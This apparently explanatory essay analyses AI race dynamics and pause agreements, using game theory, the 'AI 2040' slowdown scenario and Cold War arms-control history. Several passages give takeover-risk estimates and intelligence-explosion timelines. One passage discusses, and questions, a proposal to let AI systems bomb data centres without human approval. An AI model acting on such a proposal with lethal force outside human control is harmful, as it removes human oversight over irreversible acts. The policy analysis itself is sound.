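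In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone is worth 5, a safer race makes the deal harder to sustain. If the game repeats, a state can break the deal and get 5 once, then 2 in every later round, or keep the deal and get 4 every round. Keeping it is at least as good if the chance of another round is always at least 1/3. If a safer race is worth 3 instead of 2, that chance has to be at least 1/2.

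But a threat also has to be believable. A government that expects to be helpless in a race might ignore a breach or give in, and a rival that knows this has less to fear from cheating. The most useful fallback for a negotiator therefore helps the side that kept the deal without helping the cheat. A protected reserve of chips that a country can use only after inspectors confirm a breach would come close to this, if both sides trusted the inspectors.

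### What if an agreement collapses?

An agreement can make a later race more dangerous. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes this argument about the slowdown in *AI 2040*. In that scenario, the US and China pause progress in AI software around 2030 but keep building data centres, partly because safer methods need more computing power. If the deal fails, all of the computing power in those data centres is available for a race.

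The argument concerns an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software:

1. The world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040.
2. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.
3. A collapse in 2033 would therefore lead to one 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast, and a collapse in 2040 to one about 600 times as fast.
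4. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

Companies would also have published algorithms that the deal forbids them to use, and a cheat could start using them almost immediately. Forethought expects both problems to make the pause unstable. If one secret project could reach superintelligence within a week, each side would be tempted to start before the other did.

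How much this matters depends on the danger without a deal. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, agrees that the extra computing power could easily make a failed slowdown worse than no slowdown. It cites a colleague's estimate of about a 50% chance that a deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. Suppose the risk of takeover is 5% if the deal holds and x if it collapses. With even odds of collapse, the overall risk is 2.5% + x/2. If the risk without any deal is 45%, the deal lowers the overall risk as long as x is below 85%. If the risk without a deal is only 10%, x has to be below 15%, and a much faster race could easily push it higher than that.

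A faster race also has two opposing effects in the stag hunt. If the only change is that a mutual race becomes more dangerous, and so is worth 1 instead of 2, the confidence needed for restraint falls to 1/2. But the extra computing power makes a secret head start more valuable. If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 3.8 at the same time, the confidence needed rises to 5/6, so both sides could be closer to starting a race even though they fear it more than before.

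The answer in *AI 2040* is the mutually vulnerable data centres mentioned earlier, with the new American ones in Mongolia and the new Chinese ones in Canada. Their chips also need regular permission from the other country to keep running. As insurance, each side keeps a smaller protected reserve, called cold storage, that roughly preserves the balance of computing power from before the deal. Without it, the US would permanently give up its lead by signing, so it would probably refuse.

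Forethought has three doubts about this arrangement. Inspectors might take days to detect a breach, by which time the explosion could be over. The cheating side could send troops to defend its data centres. Above all, the other side might decide not to destroy them. If the US cheats, China can destroy American data centres and lose its own in return, or it can join the race and keep them. Stopping the cheating side from rebuilding would also require destroying chip factories and robots, and therefore most of the physical economy that the deal had created.

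The insurance makes China's threat even harder to believe. In 2040, the US would have 35% of the world's computing power and China 20%. After mutual destruction, only the reserves would be left, and the US would have ten times as much computing power as China. The US would lose an enormous amount of wealth but recover its lead, so it would have less to fear from a breakdown than China. Giving China more in reserve would make its threat more believable, but it would be harder to persuade the US to accept this.

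Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that making data centres vulnerable doesn't necessarily make a deal stable, since it may encourage one side to strike first or seize them. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a breach. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy, and governments would have to trust AI with weapons during a pause meant to find out whether AI can be trusted.

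Planning for a deal's collapse is more likely to steady the deal if it reduces what a cheat could gain than if it depends on retaliation that nobody wants to carry out. Forethought, which is sympathetic to Plan A overall, leans towards freezing the building of chips and data centres while allowing slow progress in software. A cheat would then have much less computing power to race with, whether or not anybody retaliated.

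Starting with software has drawbacks too. Software is easier to steal than data centres, and progress in software may favour systems that reason in a form people can't read. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but it would start with software because that choice is easier to reverse. Governments could still build more data centres later, but if they started with hardware and changed their minds, they would have to destroy the ones they had.

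## Have past arms races started because each side expected the other to race?

A government may race because it doubts its rival's restraint, but it may also race for reasons that have nothing to do with the rival's plans. A mistaken expectation caused a race only if the rival would also have held back. Three Cold War cases help test this, because archives and participants have since revealed much of what each side believed and what the other was doing.

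### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950

In September 1949, President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic explosion. Within two weeks, Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, urged his colleagues to build a hydrogen bomb. The commission consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer. The advisers thought the bomb had a better than even chance of working within five years and expected it to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing atomic bombs.

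All eight members present hoped that nobody would build the hydrogen bomb, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise. Oppenheimer and five others wanted an unconditional commitment not to develop it. They thought American work on the bomb would not deter the Soviets from building their own, and that the United States could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs if the Soviets used one. The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge. Nobody could be confident that a hydrogen bomb worked without testing it, and other countries could probably detect a test, so the pledge might work without inspectors.

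*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) adds that Fermi reluctantly accepted that America would have to build the bomb if the Soviets did. So he favored seeking an agreement first, with building the bomb as the fallback if that failed.

Truman never considered that option. Secretary of State Dean Acheson asked why American restraint should lead to Soviet restraint, and got no convincing answer from the opponents of the bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that holding back unilaterally would not stop anybody else. On 31 January 1950, Truman met with his three advisers for seven minutes and asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They nodded, and he said there was no choice. His question was about Soviet capability, so the answer would have been yes even if Stalin had been willing to give up the bomb.

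McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described that meeting in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He thought Truman gave the right answer to a question that was much too narrow. The United States could have proposed a ban on thermonuclear tests that let both sides continue theoretical work, and each side could have monitored the ban from outside the other's territory. Nobody studied the idea for the president. Bundy blamed secrecy, narrow staff work and the hostility between the bomb's supporters and opponents.

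He also reported that Oppenheimer had warned a State Department colleague that any arms control plan less binding than the existing American proposal would cause too much dissent inside the government to be approved in time. This resembles what critics of fallback plans fear, since a low estimate of what was feasible may have kept a possible agreement from reaching the president. Bundy wondered whether this estimate was why Oppenheimer supported a blunter policy, but admitted that he couldn't know.

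The United States might have lost little by trying for a ban. Strauss believed that waiting would have left the country at the Soviet Union's mercy. The physicist Herbert York later compared the two countries' tests and concluded that the Americans could have done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test and still caught up in time. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, supports York on the timing. The Soviets tested a bomb that matched the American design three years after the Americans tested theirs. People often say the gap was only ten months because they count the bomb the Soviets tested in August 1953, which was a different and weaker design.

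In stag hunt terms, if York was right, holding back alone was less risky than Truman thought, so Truman needed less confidence that Stalin would hold back too. Bundy accepted York's technical argument but not the political one, because a president who had held back would have suffered terribly at home if the Soviets had then tested a bomb.

### What the Soviet leaders were doing

When Bundy wrote, he knew of no sign that the Soviet leaders had hesitated. Later evidence is more complicated. According to *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996), by the Soviet weapons physicist German Goncharov, the spy Klaus Fuchs handed over papers on the American Super in March 1948, and Soviet leaders took them as direct evidence that the Americans might be making major advances. In June they started the first official Soviet programme on such a bomb, ordering their scientists to find out whether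 it was feasible.

The papers described a theoretical design, and the Americans did not yet know how to build a working hydrogen bomb. The leak of this preliminary study helped persuade the Soviet Union to start its own, and Soviet scientists spent years on a version of the same design before proving that it could not work.

By mid-1949, Soviet scientists had recommendations ready for a larger research effort. But Soviet leaders made no new decisions about the hydrogen bomb until Truman's announcement, according to Goncharov in *The Race Accelerates*. A special committee discussed the programme within four days, and on 26 February 1950 the government ordered scientists to build the bomb. After the first large American thermonuclear test in November 1952, Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet nuclear project, demanded that the scientists make every effort to finish it.

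This is good evidence that American decisions affected the timing of the Soviet programme, but weaker evidence that the Soviets would have stayed out of a race that America didn't start. Goncharov gives the order of events but not the Soviet leaders' reasons for waiting. They may have been waiting to finish the ordinary atomic bomb, which they tested in August 1949.

Andrei Sakharov, who devised the bomb tested in 1953 and later became a dissident, thought American restraint would have failed. He believed Soviet leaders would have seen it as either a trick to avoid or stupidity to exploit. He also dismissed the agreement that Fermi and Rabi proposed. His opinion deserves weight because he knew the programme from inside and had no wish to flatter its leaders. But in 1949 he was a 28-year-old theorist, far from Stalin's inner circle, and he was describing a choice those leaders never faced.

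The historian David Holloway reaches a similar conclusion from different evidence. According to a review of his book *Stalin and the Bomb* at Amok Dispatch, he doubts that American restraint would have changed Soviet policy, because Stalin was so suspicious. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), he says that when spies in Britain sent accurate reports on the atomic bomb in 1941, Beria suspected a trap, partly because the information was too good. Leaders this suspicious might well have taken an American promise of restraint for a trick.

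The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Stalin's government could have sped up in response to America and still have refused to stop if America had stopped. In that case, Truman's announcement made the Soviet bomb come sooner, but he was still correct that the Soviets would build one.

Bundy's proposal for a test ban was still worth making, because it needed little trust. A Soviet test would have revealed the cheating and, if York is right, left time to respond. Bundy complained that nobody asked Stalin, though he never claimed that Stalin would have accepted. By 1952 it was nearly too late. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, privately urged Acheson to head off the first full test, but Acheson thought the programme had too much momentum to stop.

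### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In the late 1950s, many Americans feared a Soviet missile force that, unlike the Soviet programme Truman had feared, turned out not to exist. In December 1957, US intelligence agencies judged that Soviet testing of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) had an extremely high priority and was perhaps already a crash programme. The table gives some of the forecasts that followed.

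| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Date it refers to | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies | 1958 | 1960 | 100 |
| US intelligence agencies | 1958 | 1961 or 1962 | 500 |
| CIA | 1960 | Mid-1961 | 150 |
| Army and Navy | 1960 | Mid-1961 | 50 |
| Air Force | 1960 | Mid-1961 | 200 |

The 1958 figures come from the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*, and the 1960 figures come from a CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). Newspapers printed even larger numbers. According to Military Wiki, the columnist Joseph Alsop cited classified intelligence in 1959 when he wrote that the Soviets might have 1,500 missiles by 1963, against 130 American ones.

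The Soviet Union had deployed four, all R-7 missiles at Plesetsk, north of Moscow. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later called the R-7 "only a symbolic counterthreat", according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. The CIA's forecast for mid-1961 was almost 40 times too high, and even the Army and Navy's was more than 12 times too high.

An essay by the CIA (1975) attributes the dispute to a lack of information, which lasted until spies, intercepted communications and photographs supplied it in late 1961. Until then, forecasters relied heavily on what Soviet industry could produce. The 1958 forecast gave the number of missiles the Soviets could have if they chose to build them. As in Truman's meeting, an estimate of what the rival could do was used in place of an estimate of what it intended.

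Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. A 1961 *National Intelligence Estimate* in the State Department's published records says that Soviet propaganda had carefully built an image of great ICBM strength. Khrushchev's boasts made his country look powerful at no expense, but they also gave Americans a reason to build more missiles than he could match.

In September 1961, US intelligence corrected its estimate using the first definite identification of Soviet missile bases. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961) cut the estimated number of Soviet launchers able to hit the United States to between 10 and 25.

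The American build-up continued anyway. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, asked whether the planned force was too large, since it was based partly on an exaggerated estimate. He also worried that it might lead the Soviets to build more. Alain Enthoven, a Pentagon analyst, found that extra warheads soon added little because the Soviet Union had few large cities. Weapons and Warfare reports that their arguments had limited effect, and that a November meeting set the number of ICBMs at 1,200.

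If fear of Soviet missiles had been the only reason for the build-up, the new estimate should have reduced it sharply. Perhaps the false belief had already led to contracts and political promises that outlasted it. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and he sped up two missile programmes in his first months as president. Or perhaps the armed forces and Congress would have demanded a large force whatever the Soviets had. The timing fits both explanations, and most likely both are partly true.

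It is harder to judge whether the Soviets would have matched a smaller American force. By 1959 they were developing better missiles, including the R-16, which became their standard ICBM for much of the 1960s. So they were going to build some missiles anyway, but an American lead of hundreds gave them a strong reason to build many more.

### McNamara against Wohlstetter

Robert McNamara, defence secretary during the build-up, gave the best-known account of it in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967. He said that in 1961 the Soviets had few missiles but could build a great many. The United States had no evidence that they planned to use all of this capacity, but it had to insure against the possibility. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, it would not have needed such a large force. The Soviets then reacted to the American build-up. McNamara called this the "action-reaction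 phenomenon" and thought it drove the arms race.

In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter disputed the claim that Americans kept building weapons because they exaggerated the Soviet threat. If that were true, their forecasts should have been too high. He compared the Defense Department's forecasts from the 1960s and early 1970s with the missiles and bombers the Soviets later deployed. In 51 comparisons, the middle of the forecast range was too high only twice, and the top only nine times. He also found that American spending on strategic weapons had fallen, which one would not expect in an arms spiral.

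Official forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers had come down. The CIA had once predicted 400 by mid-1963, but a later estimate published by the State Department was for 205 to 235 in mid-1964 and 250 to 350 in mid-1965. In 1965, McNamara said there was no sign that the Soviets were trying to build a nuclear force as large as America's. By October 1972, the Soviets had about 1,500 ICBM launchers, and the United States had 1,054.

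Both men could be right, because they were mostly describing different years. McNamara was explaining decisions made during and just after the missile gap, when Washington had exaggerated Soviet numbers or planned for the worst. Wohlstetter's comparisons cover forecasts made after analysts had learned from that mistake and perhaps overcorrected. His figures show that Americans didn't always exaggerate, but they can't explain why the Soviets built so many missiles, because they only show what American forecasters expected.

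McNamara's theory could still explain the Soviet build-up as a delayed response to the American force of the early 1960s. But the Soviets kept building after the American total stopped growing in 1967, and went well past it. If they had only wanted to catch up, they could have stopped sooner, though they might have kept going because they feared another American surge.

This period is also a rough test of whether optimism about a rival is enough to prevent a race. The United States expected the Soviet Union to build fewer missiles than it did, and it stopped adding ICBMs of its own. But American expectations could affect only the American side of the race, and the Soviet Union kept adding ICBMs until the two countries agreed on a freeze in 1972.

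### Soviet biological weapons after 1972

In November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks, keeping only defensive research. His decision didn't depend on what the Soviets did. In 1972, the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a convention that bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons but has no inspections.

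The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its programme. From the early 1970s, it built up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid much of the work. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

Some of the people who ran the Soviet biological weapons programme believed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement that the United States would end its offensive programme. They thought the Americans had only hidden their work better. Nixon had in fact closed the programme, and Alibek changed his mind after visiting American sites in December 1991.

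American intelligence may have contributed to their mistake. In a 2000 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and intelligence analyst, described a deception operation from around the time of Nixon's decision. Double agents told Soviet military intelligence that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. Garthoff suggested that these reports encouraged the Soviets to expand their own programme, in the belief that America was breaking the convention.

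The evidence for this is thin. There is reasonably good evidence that the deception took place, and the false reports did come shortly before the expansion. But no known Soviet document shows that the leaders who approved the expansion relied on them. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. Leading scientists, above all the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, were also telling officials that the country was falling behind in genetics and that the new methods had military uses. Cheating on the convention was also tempting because a country that did so was unlikely to be caught.

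Even if the Soviets sincerely suspected that the Americans had a programme, that doesn't prove they would have stopped if they had known the truth. The belief suited people whose jobs and budgets depended on there being an American programme to match. The deception probably made expansion easier to justify, but the Soviet programme might well have grown without it.

Here, unlike in 1950, one side tried restraint, and the other did not match it. That is discouraging for a unilateral AI pause, but the lesson is limited. Moscow could not confirm that American laboratories had stopped, and the defensive research that Nixon kept could look much like preparation for an attack, as Jervis's security dilemma would predict. A pause that rivals could check might have a better chance, but only if the rival also wanted to stop.

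### Where the expectations came from

Very few of these beliefs came from published plans. Truman's advisers based theirs on years of hostility and an estimate of Soviet abilities. Stolen papers alarmed Stalin's government in 1948. Belief in a missile gap came from secret forecasts and Soviet boasting, though leaks and newspaper columns spread it. The deception about biological weapons was passed through double agents.

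Two official announcements come closest to the kind of publication that critics of fallback plans worry about. Truman said publicly only that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue, and Moscow was discussing its own programme within days. When Nixon said that America would give up biological weapons, Soviet officials thought he was lying. Two cases prove little, but they fit Yoder's argument that reassuring a rival is harder than threatening one. If governments generally believe bad news about a rival more readily than good news, an official plan to race could do harm that a later promise of restraint would not undo.

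Both presidents, however, were announcing decisions about programmes they controlled, which no safety researcher can do. The Fuchs papers are a better comparison in one way, since they were technical work and not a decision to build anything. But Soviet leaders got them from a spy inside the Western nuclear programme, so the papers seemed to reveal some of what the American government was hiding.

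The three cases also can't show how often pessimism leads to a race, because they are famous for the build-ups that followed. A fair count would include the times when governments expected the worst of a rival and still held back, which are less well documented. Fermi's proposal to combine an agreement with a fallback might have been the most useful test, but the committee's report was secret and nobody put the proposal to Moscow.

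## What happened to arms talks when governments announced a fallback?

Fermi wanted to offer Moscow an agreement and keep the hydrogen bomb as the fallback, but nobody made the offer. In other cases, governments did tell their rivals what they would do if arms talks failed. The results ranged from complete failure to a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. It is hard to tell how much the fallback contributed to these results, because other factors usually favored the same outcome.

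### Larger battleships if Japan stayed out

From 1922, the main naval powers limited the size of their battleships by treaty. Japan decided in 1934 to leave the system, and in January 1936 it walked out of talks on a successor treaty. Britain, the United States and France signed one in London two months later. It limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 14 inches, down from 16. According to the naval history site Naval Gazing (2019), Britain proposed the smaller guns because it didn't believe a balanced design of that weight could carry larger ones and still be fast enough.

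The three signatories didn't want to be outgunned by a country that had refused to sign, so they wrote a fallback into the treaty. If any of the five powers from 1922 had not accepted the 14-inch limit by April 1937, the limit would go back to 16 inches. Another clause let a signatory exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty did, as long as the signatory notified and consulted the others. These became known as escalator clauses.

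Japan refused, and the gun limit rose in the spring of 1937. American designers had prepared for this by giving their new battleships turrets that could be exchanged for ones with 16-inch guns, and the navy switched to the larger gun. Britain had ordered 14-inch guns early so that its ships would be ready in time, and had to keep them. In February 1938, the three powers asked Japan whether it was building ships of more than 35,000 tons. Japan wouldn't say, so they invoked the other clause and in June raised the limit to 45,000 tons.

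Japan had already begun building the *Yamato* the previous November, with 18-inch guns and a displacement of more than 60,000 tons. Its navy had started designing the ship in 1934, so the escalator clauses can't have provoked it. The clauses let three countries keep some limits among themselves after a fourth refused, and when those limits failed, they rose by a step instead of disappearing. But the treaty now restrained only the countries that were not racing, and they suspended it when war began in 1939.

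The clauses also depended on knowing what Japan was building. The signatories had to act on Japan's silence, and they chose a limit nearly 20,000 tons below the ship they were trying to match. The site Navy General Board describes the escalator clause as a way for the democracies to protect themselves when they had no solid evidence that anyone was cheating. It adds that in January 1936, before it signed, Britain had approved a schedule for ten new battleships by 1940–41. Britain's main fallback was therefore the building programme, and the clauses only affected how large the ships could be.

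### Making bombs until control worked

On 14 June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a new United Nations commission with an American plan for controlling atomic weapons. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, and no great power could veto the punishment of a country that cheated. Baruch said in *The Baruch Plan* (1946) that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once a system of control had been "put into effective operation".

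Until then, the United States kept building bombs. Y-12, a Tennessee plant that made uranium for them, ran at full speed during the talks. On 1 July, an American task force exploded a bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and on 25 July it exploded another underwater. According to the National Security Archive, a Soviet observer in charge of uranium for the Soviet bomb project told an American scientist that the tests were meant "to frighten the Soviets" but that they were not afraid.

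Some Americans thought this undermined the offer. *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (Wallace, 1946), a letter from the commerce secretary to President Truman, listed the Bikini tests, continued bomb production, the new long-range bombers and the search for air bases. Wallace warned that other countries must think America was "only paying lip service to peace". He asked how Americans would feel if Russia had the bomb and they did not. Truman later asked him to resign.

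The order of the steps made the problem worse, because each government wanted the other to give up its main advantage first. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, before the United States gave up anything comparable. Wallace complained that Russia had only two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, and that America wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. The Soviet reply, five days after Baruch's speech, reversed the order. Every country would destroy its atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, and measures to ensure compliance would come afterwards.

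An earlier American proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, had included a different kind of fallback. The international authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if the system broke down, no country would be far ahead. The data centres in *AI 2040*'s Plan A, each within reach of the other side, have a similar purpose. Baruch's plan also spread out the plants, but the debate over it was mostly about vetoes and punishment.

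The commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

The best alternative explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb whatever America did. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* dates Stalin's crash programme to August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. In the autumn of 1946, a Soviet diplomat told Baruch's aide Franklin Lindsay that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Lindsay concluded that even stopping bomb production would not persuade the Russians to accept inspection. This was only one conversation, and Lindsay worked for Baruch, whose plan was failing, but the Soviet evidence supports his conclusion.

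Andrei Gromyko, who gave the Soviet reply in 1946, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. He added that Stalin well understood that Truman would not give up his. The second remark allows a slight possibility that American bomb-making hardened Stalin's position, but there is no sign that Stalin would have stopped building his own bomb if the Americans had stopped building theirs. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes might have been enough.

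The American fallback probably did more harm in Washington than in Moscow. Many policymakers saw little need to compromise because they expected to keep their monopoly for years and to stay ahead in any race after that. A good alternative has this effect on negotiators, but this one was worse than they thought. A January 1946 war plan assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, years earlier than most American officials had expected.

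### Four safeguards for a test ban

An informal halt to nuclear testing began in 1958 and ended in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed tests and the United States soon followed. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, attribute the end of the halt to pressure on both sides to test, and say that this pressure also shaped the later treaty. The two governments had been stuck on inspections, which a ban on underground tests seemed to require. In July 1963 they left underground tests out and agreed on the rest in 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater.

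President Kennedy then needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, would support the treaty only with four safeguards:

- an aggressive programme of underground tests
- strong weapons laboratories
- the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly
- better means of detecting other countries' tests

The Arms Control Association's *1999 CTBT Safeguards* explains that the Joint Chiefs proposed a set of safeguards to win sceptics over to the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. The first, continued underground testing, was compensation that the armed forces would receive even if everybody kept the treaty. The third, readiness to resume atmospheric testing, was strictly a fallback, since it mattered only if the treaty broke down. The Senate consented to the treaty that September by 80 votes to 19.

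The safeguards were meant for senators and generals, and Moscow had already signed the treaty by the time the Senate debated them, so they can't have affected the negotiations. They may have saved the treaty in the Senate, though it might have passed anyway. In May, before the Moscow talks, 34 senators had proposed a resolution for a partial ban. According to the IAEA, they wanted America to stop atmospheric and underwater tests even if the Soviets refused. With 99 senators voting, the treaty needed 66 votes and got 80, so the safeguards were decisive only if the Joint Chiefs would have opposed the treaty without them and that opposition would have changed at least 15 votes. That is quite possible, given how much weight senators gave to military advice, but nobody can check it.

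President Clinton tried the same approach with a treaty to ban all nuclear tests, announcing a set of safeguards in 1995. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Clinton had less to offer than Kennedy because a full ban ruled out underground tests, the most valuable part of the earlier bargain.

The 1963 treaty removed a major source of radioactive fallout, but that bargain had a serious drawback because weapons development continued underground. Most of the roughly 1,000 US nuclear tests came after the treaty. The fallback itself did little harm by comparison, and the United States never used it to resume atmospheric tests.

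### One chip traded, another kept

Governments tend to change their minds about arms limits when their relative strength changes. Cooper (2025), in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip?*, gives the example of a freeze on nuclear forces. The United States proposed one in 1967, when it was ahead, and the Soviet Union, which was catching up, refused. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had the larger force and supported a freeze, while President Reagan opposed it. Cooper, a former Pentagon arms control official, concludes that the United States should build enough weapons to convince a rival it can't win a race, and offer to limit them.

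His early example is missile defence. In 1967, Soviet leaders also refused to discuss giving it up. The United States went ahead with its own system, and in 1969 President Nixon redesigned it to protect missile silos and bomber bases and renamed it Safeguard. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began that November. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites with 100 launchers at each site.

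Woolf (2020), in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, doubts that Safeguard persuaded the Soviets to accept limits. In August 1969 the vice president broke a tie in the Senate to save the programme. When Congress debated it again in 1970, the Nixon administration argued that it needed Safeguard as a bargaining chip. Soviet leaders could follow these debates, so they may not have thought the chip was worth much. They may also have wanted limits because their own defences were expensive and might not work.

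American records support some of her doubts. The *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), prepared for officials in the month of the signing, said that Congress would not pass the full version of Safeguard "under any circumstances". Those who supported a smaller version with four sites tended to do so only because it was a bargaining chip. Washington was therefore bargaining with something it probably couldn't have built. It later opened the one site it finished, but soon closed it after deciding it wasn't worth the cost.

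Moscow couldn't be sure of this, however. In December 1970 it formally proposed an agreement on missile defence alone, according to *Nixon and Arms Control*. Woolf's explanation fits that proposal, and so does Cooper's, since Congress had by then voted money for Safeguard twice. The Soviets also wanted to limit defences while continuing to modernise their own missiles. I think Safeguard probably helped, mainly because it meant both sides would have to give something up to limit defences.

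Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger hadn't planned to trade away most of the Safeguard antimissile system. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* says that the two men wanted Safeguard to protect missile sites, and that Kissinger did not at first have restrictions as sharp as the treaty's in mind. Safeguard became a bargaining chip when Congress was unwilling to support it as much else.

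Another American programme continued after part of the reason for it had gone. In the late 1960s, the United States hurried to put several warheads on each missile, each with its own target, partly to overwhelm Soviet defences. It kept the warheads after the ABM Treaty limited those defences, and the briefing notes listed this as an advantage of the agreement. The Soviets deployed their own a few years later, and many American missiles became more vulnerable to attack. A later assessment, *Salt I*, described the failure to ban these warheads while a ban was still possible as an important part of the agreements' main shortcoming.

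After 1972, Kissinger encouraged the Pentagon to develop a long-range cruise missile, a small pilotless jet that flies low to its target, so he would have something to trade in the next round of talks. In early 1976 he brought home a compromise that would have limited the missile, but the Pentagon opposed it and President Ford did not pursue it. Kissinger later complained that he hadn't realised the Pentagon would fall in love with the weapon.

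The cruise missile had become more useful, in addition to gaining the lobby that people often use to explain this outcome. Better guidance made it accurate, and in 1977 President Carter cancelled a new bomber and relied instead on cruise missiles launched from older aircraft. A promise in 1973 to give up cruise missiles would have meant giving up a less useful weapon. SALT II, a treaty signed in 1979 but never voted on by the Senate, limited the number of bombers that could carry them but restricted long-range ground- and sea-launched versions only until the end of 1981.

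### The missiles in Europe

The ground-launched version was part of the best-known fallback of the Cold War. In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. NATO had no comparable missile in Europe. Its European members worried that if they were attacked, the United States would hesitate to respond with missiles based on its own soil, because the Soviets could then strike American cities.

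In December 1979, NATO announced that it would deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983. Of these, 464 were cruise missiles and 108 were fast ballistic missiles called Pershing IIs. In the meantime, the United States would negotiate with Moscow over limits on such weapons. This became known as the dual-track decision.

NATO's missile deployment was less clearly conditional on the talks than its reputation suggests. Cooper emphasises the four-year delay, which gave the Soviets time to negotiate an alternative. But Woolf points out that NATO said it needed new missiles even if Moscow limited the SS-20, and Carter's negotiators wanted equal limits, not a ban. At first, then, successful talks would probably have reduced the deployment without cancelling it. In November 1981, Reagan offered to cancel it if the Soviets scrapped all their intermediate-range missiles. Moscow rejected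 this "zero option".

The first missiles arrived in November 1983 despite huge protests in Western Europe, and the Soviets walked out of these talks and the parallel talks on long-range weapons. For more than a year, the fallback seemed to have ended the negotiations it was meant to help. In January 1985, the two foreign ministers agreed to restart talks, which resumed in March, the same month Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. In December 1987, Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By Woolf's count, the Soviets destroyed about 1,750 missiles and the Americans 846, and each side let the other's inspectors in to check.

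Historians and former officials still disagree about why the Soviets accepted. Cooper interviewed Americans who had worked on the policy, and several credited the missiles. M. Elaine Bunn, who worked on the negotiations, called the deployments "absolutely essential" because they showed Moscow that it couldn't divide NATO. The interviewees knew how Soviet negotiators behaved, but they didn't hear what Soviet leaders said to each other, and they had a stake in the policy's success. Cooper's best evidence is the timing, since Moscow agreed to resume talks two months before Gorbachev took power.

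Woolf and the Russian arms control expert Pavel Podvig give more credit to Gorbachev, who wanted to reform the Soviet economy and improve relations with the West. Woolf observes that previous Soviet leaders had responded to the same missiles by leaving the talks. The new talks made little progress until 1986, and Gorbachev made the concessions that brought the Soviet position close to Reagan's original offer. The Soviet return in January 1985 is also weaker evidence than it seems that the missiles worked, because the new talks also covered weapons in space, and Soviet leaders were anxious about the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles.

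Cooper replies that the cost of the arms race may have helped Gorbachev rise and given him a reason to seek better relations. That could be true, but it makes the theory very hard to test, because the theory would then credit the missiles with whatever Gorbachev did. Cooper acknowledges recent scholarship that questions whether the arms race of the 1980s drove the Soviet economy to collapse.

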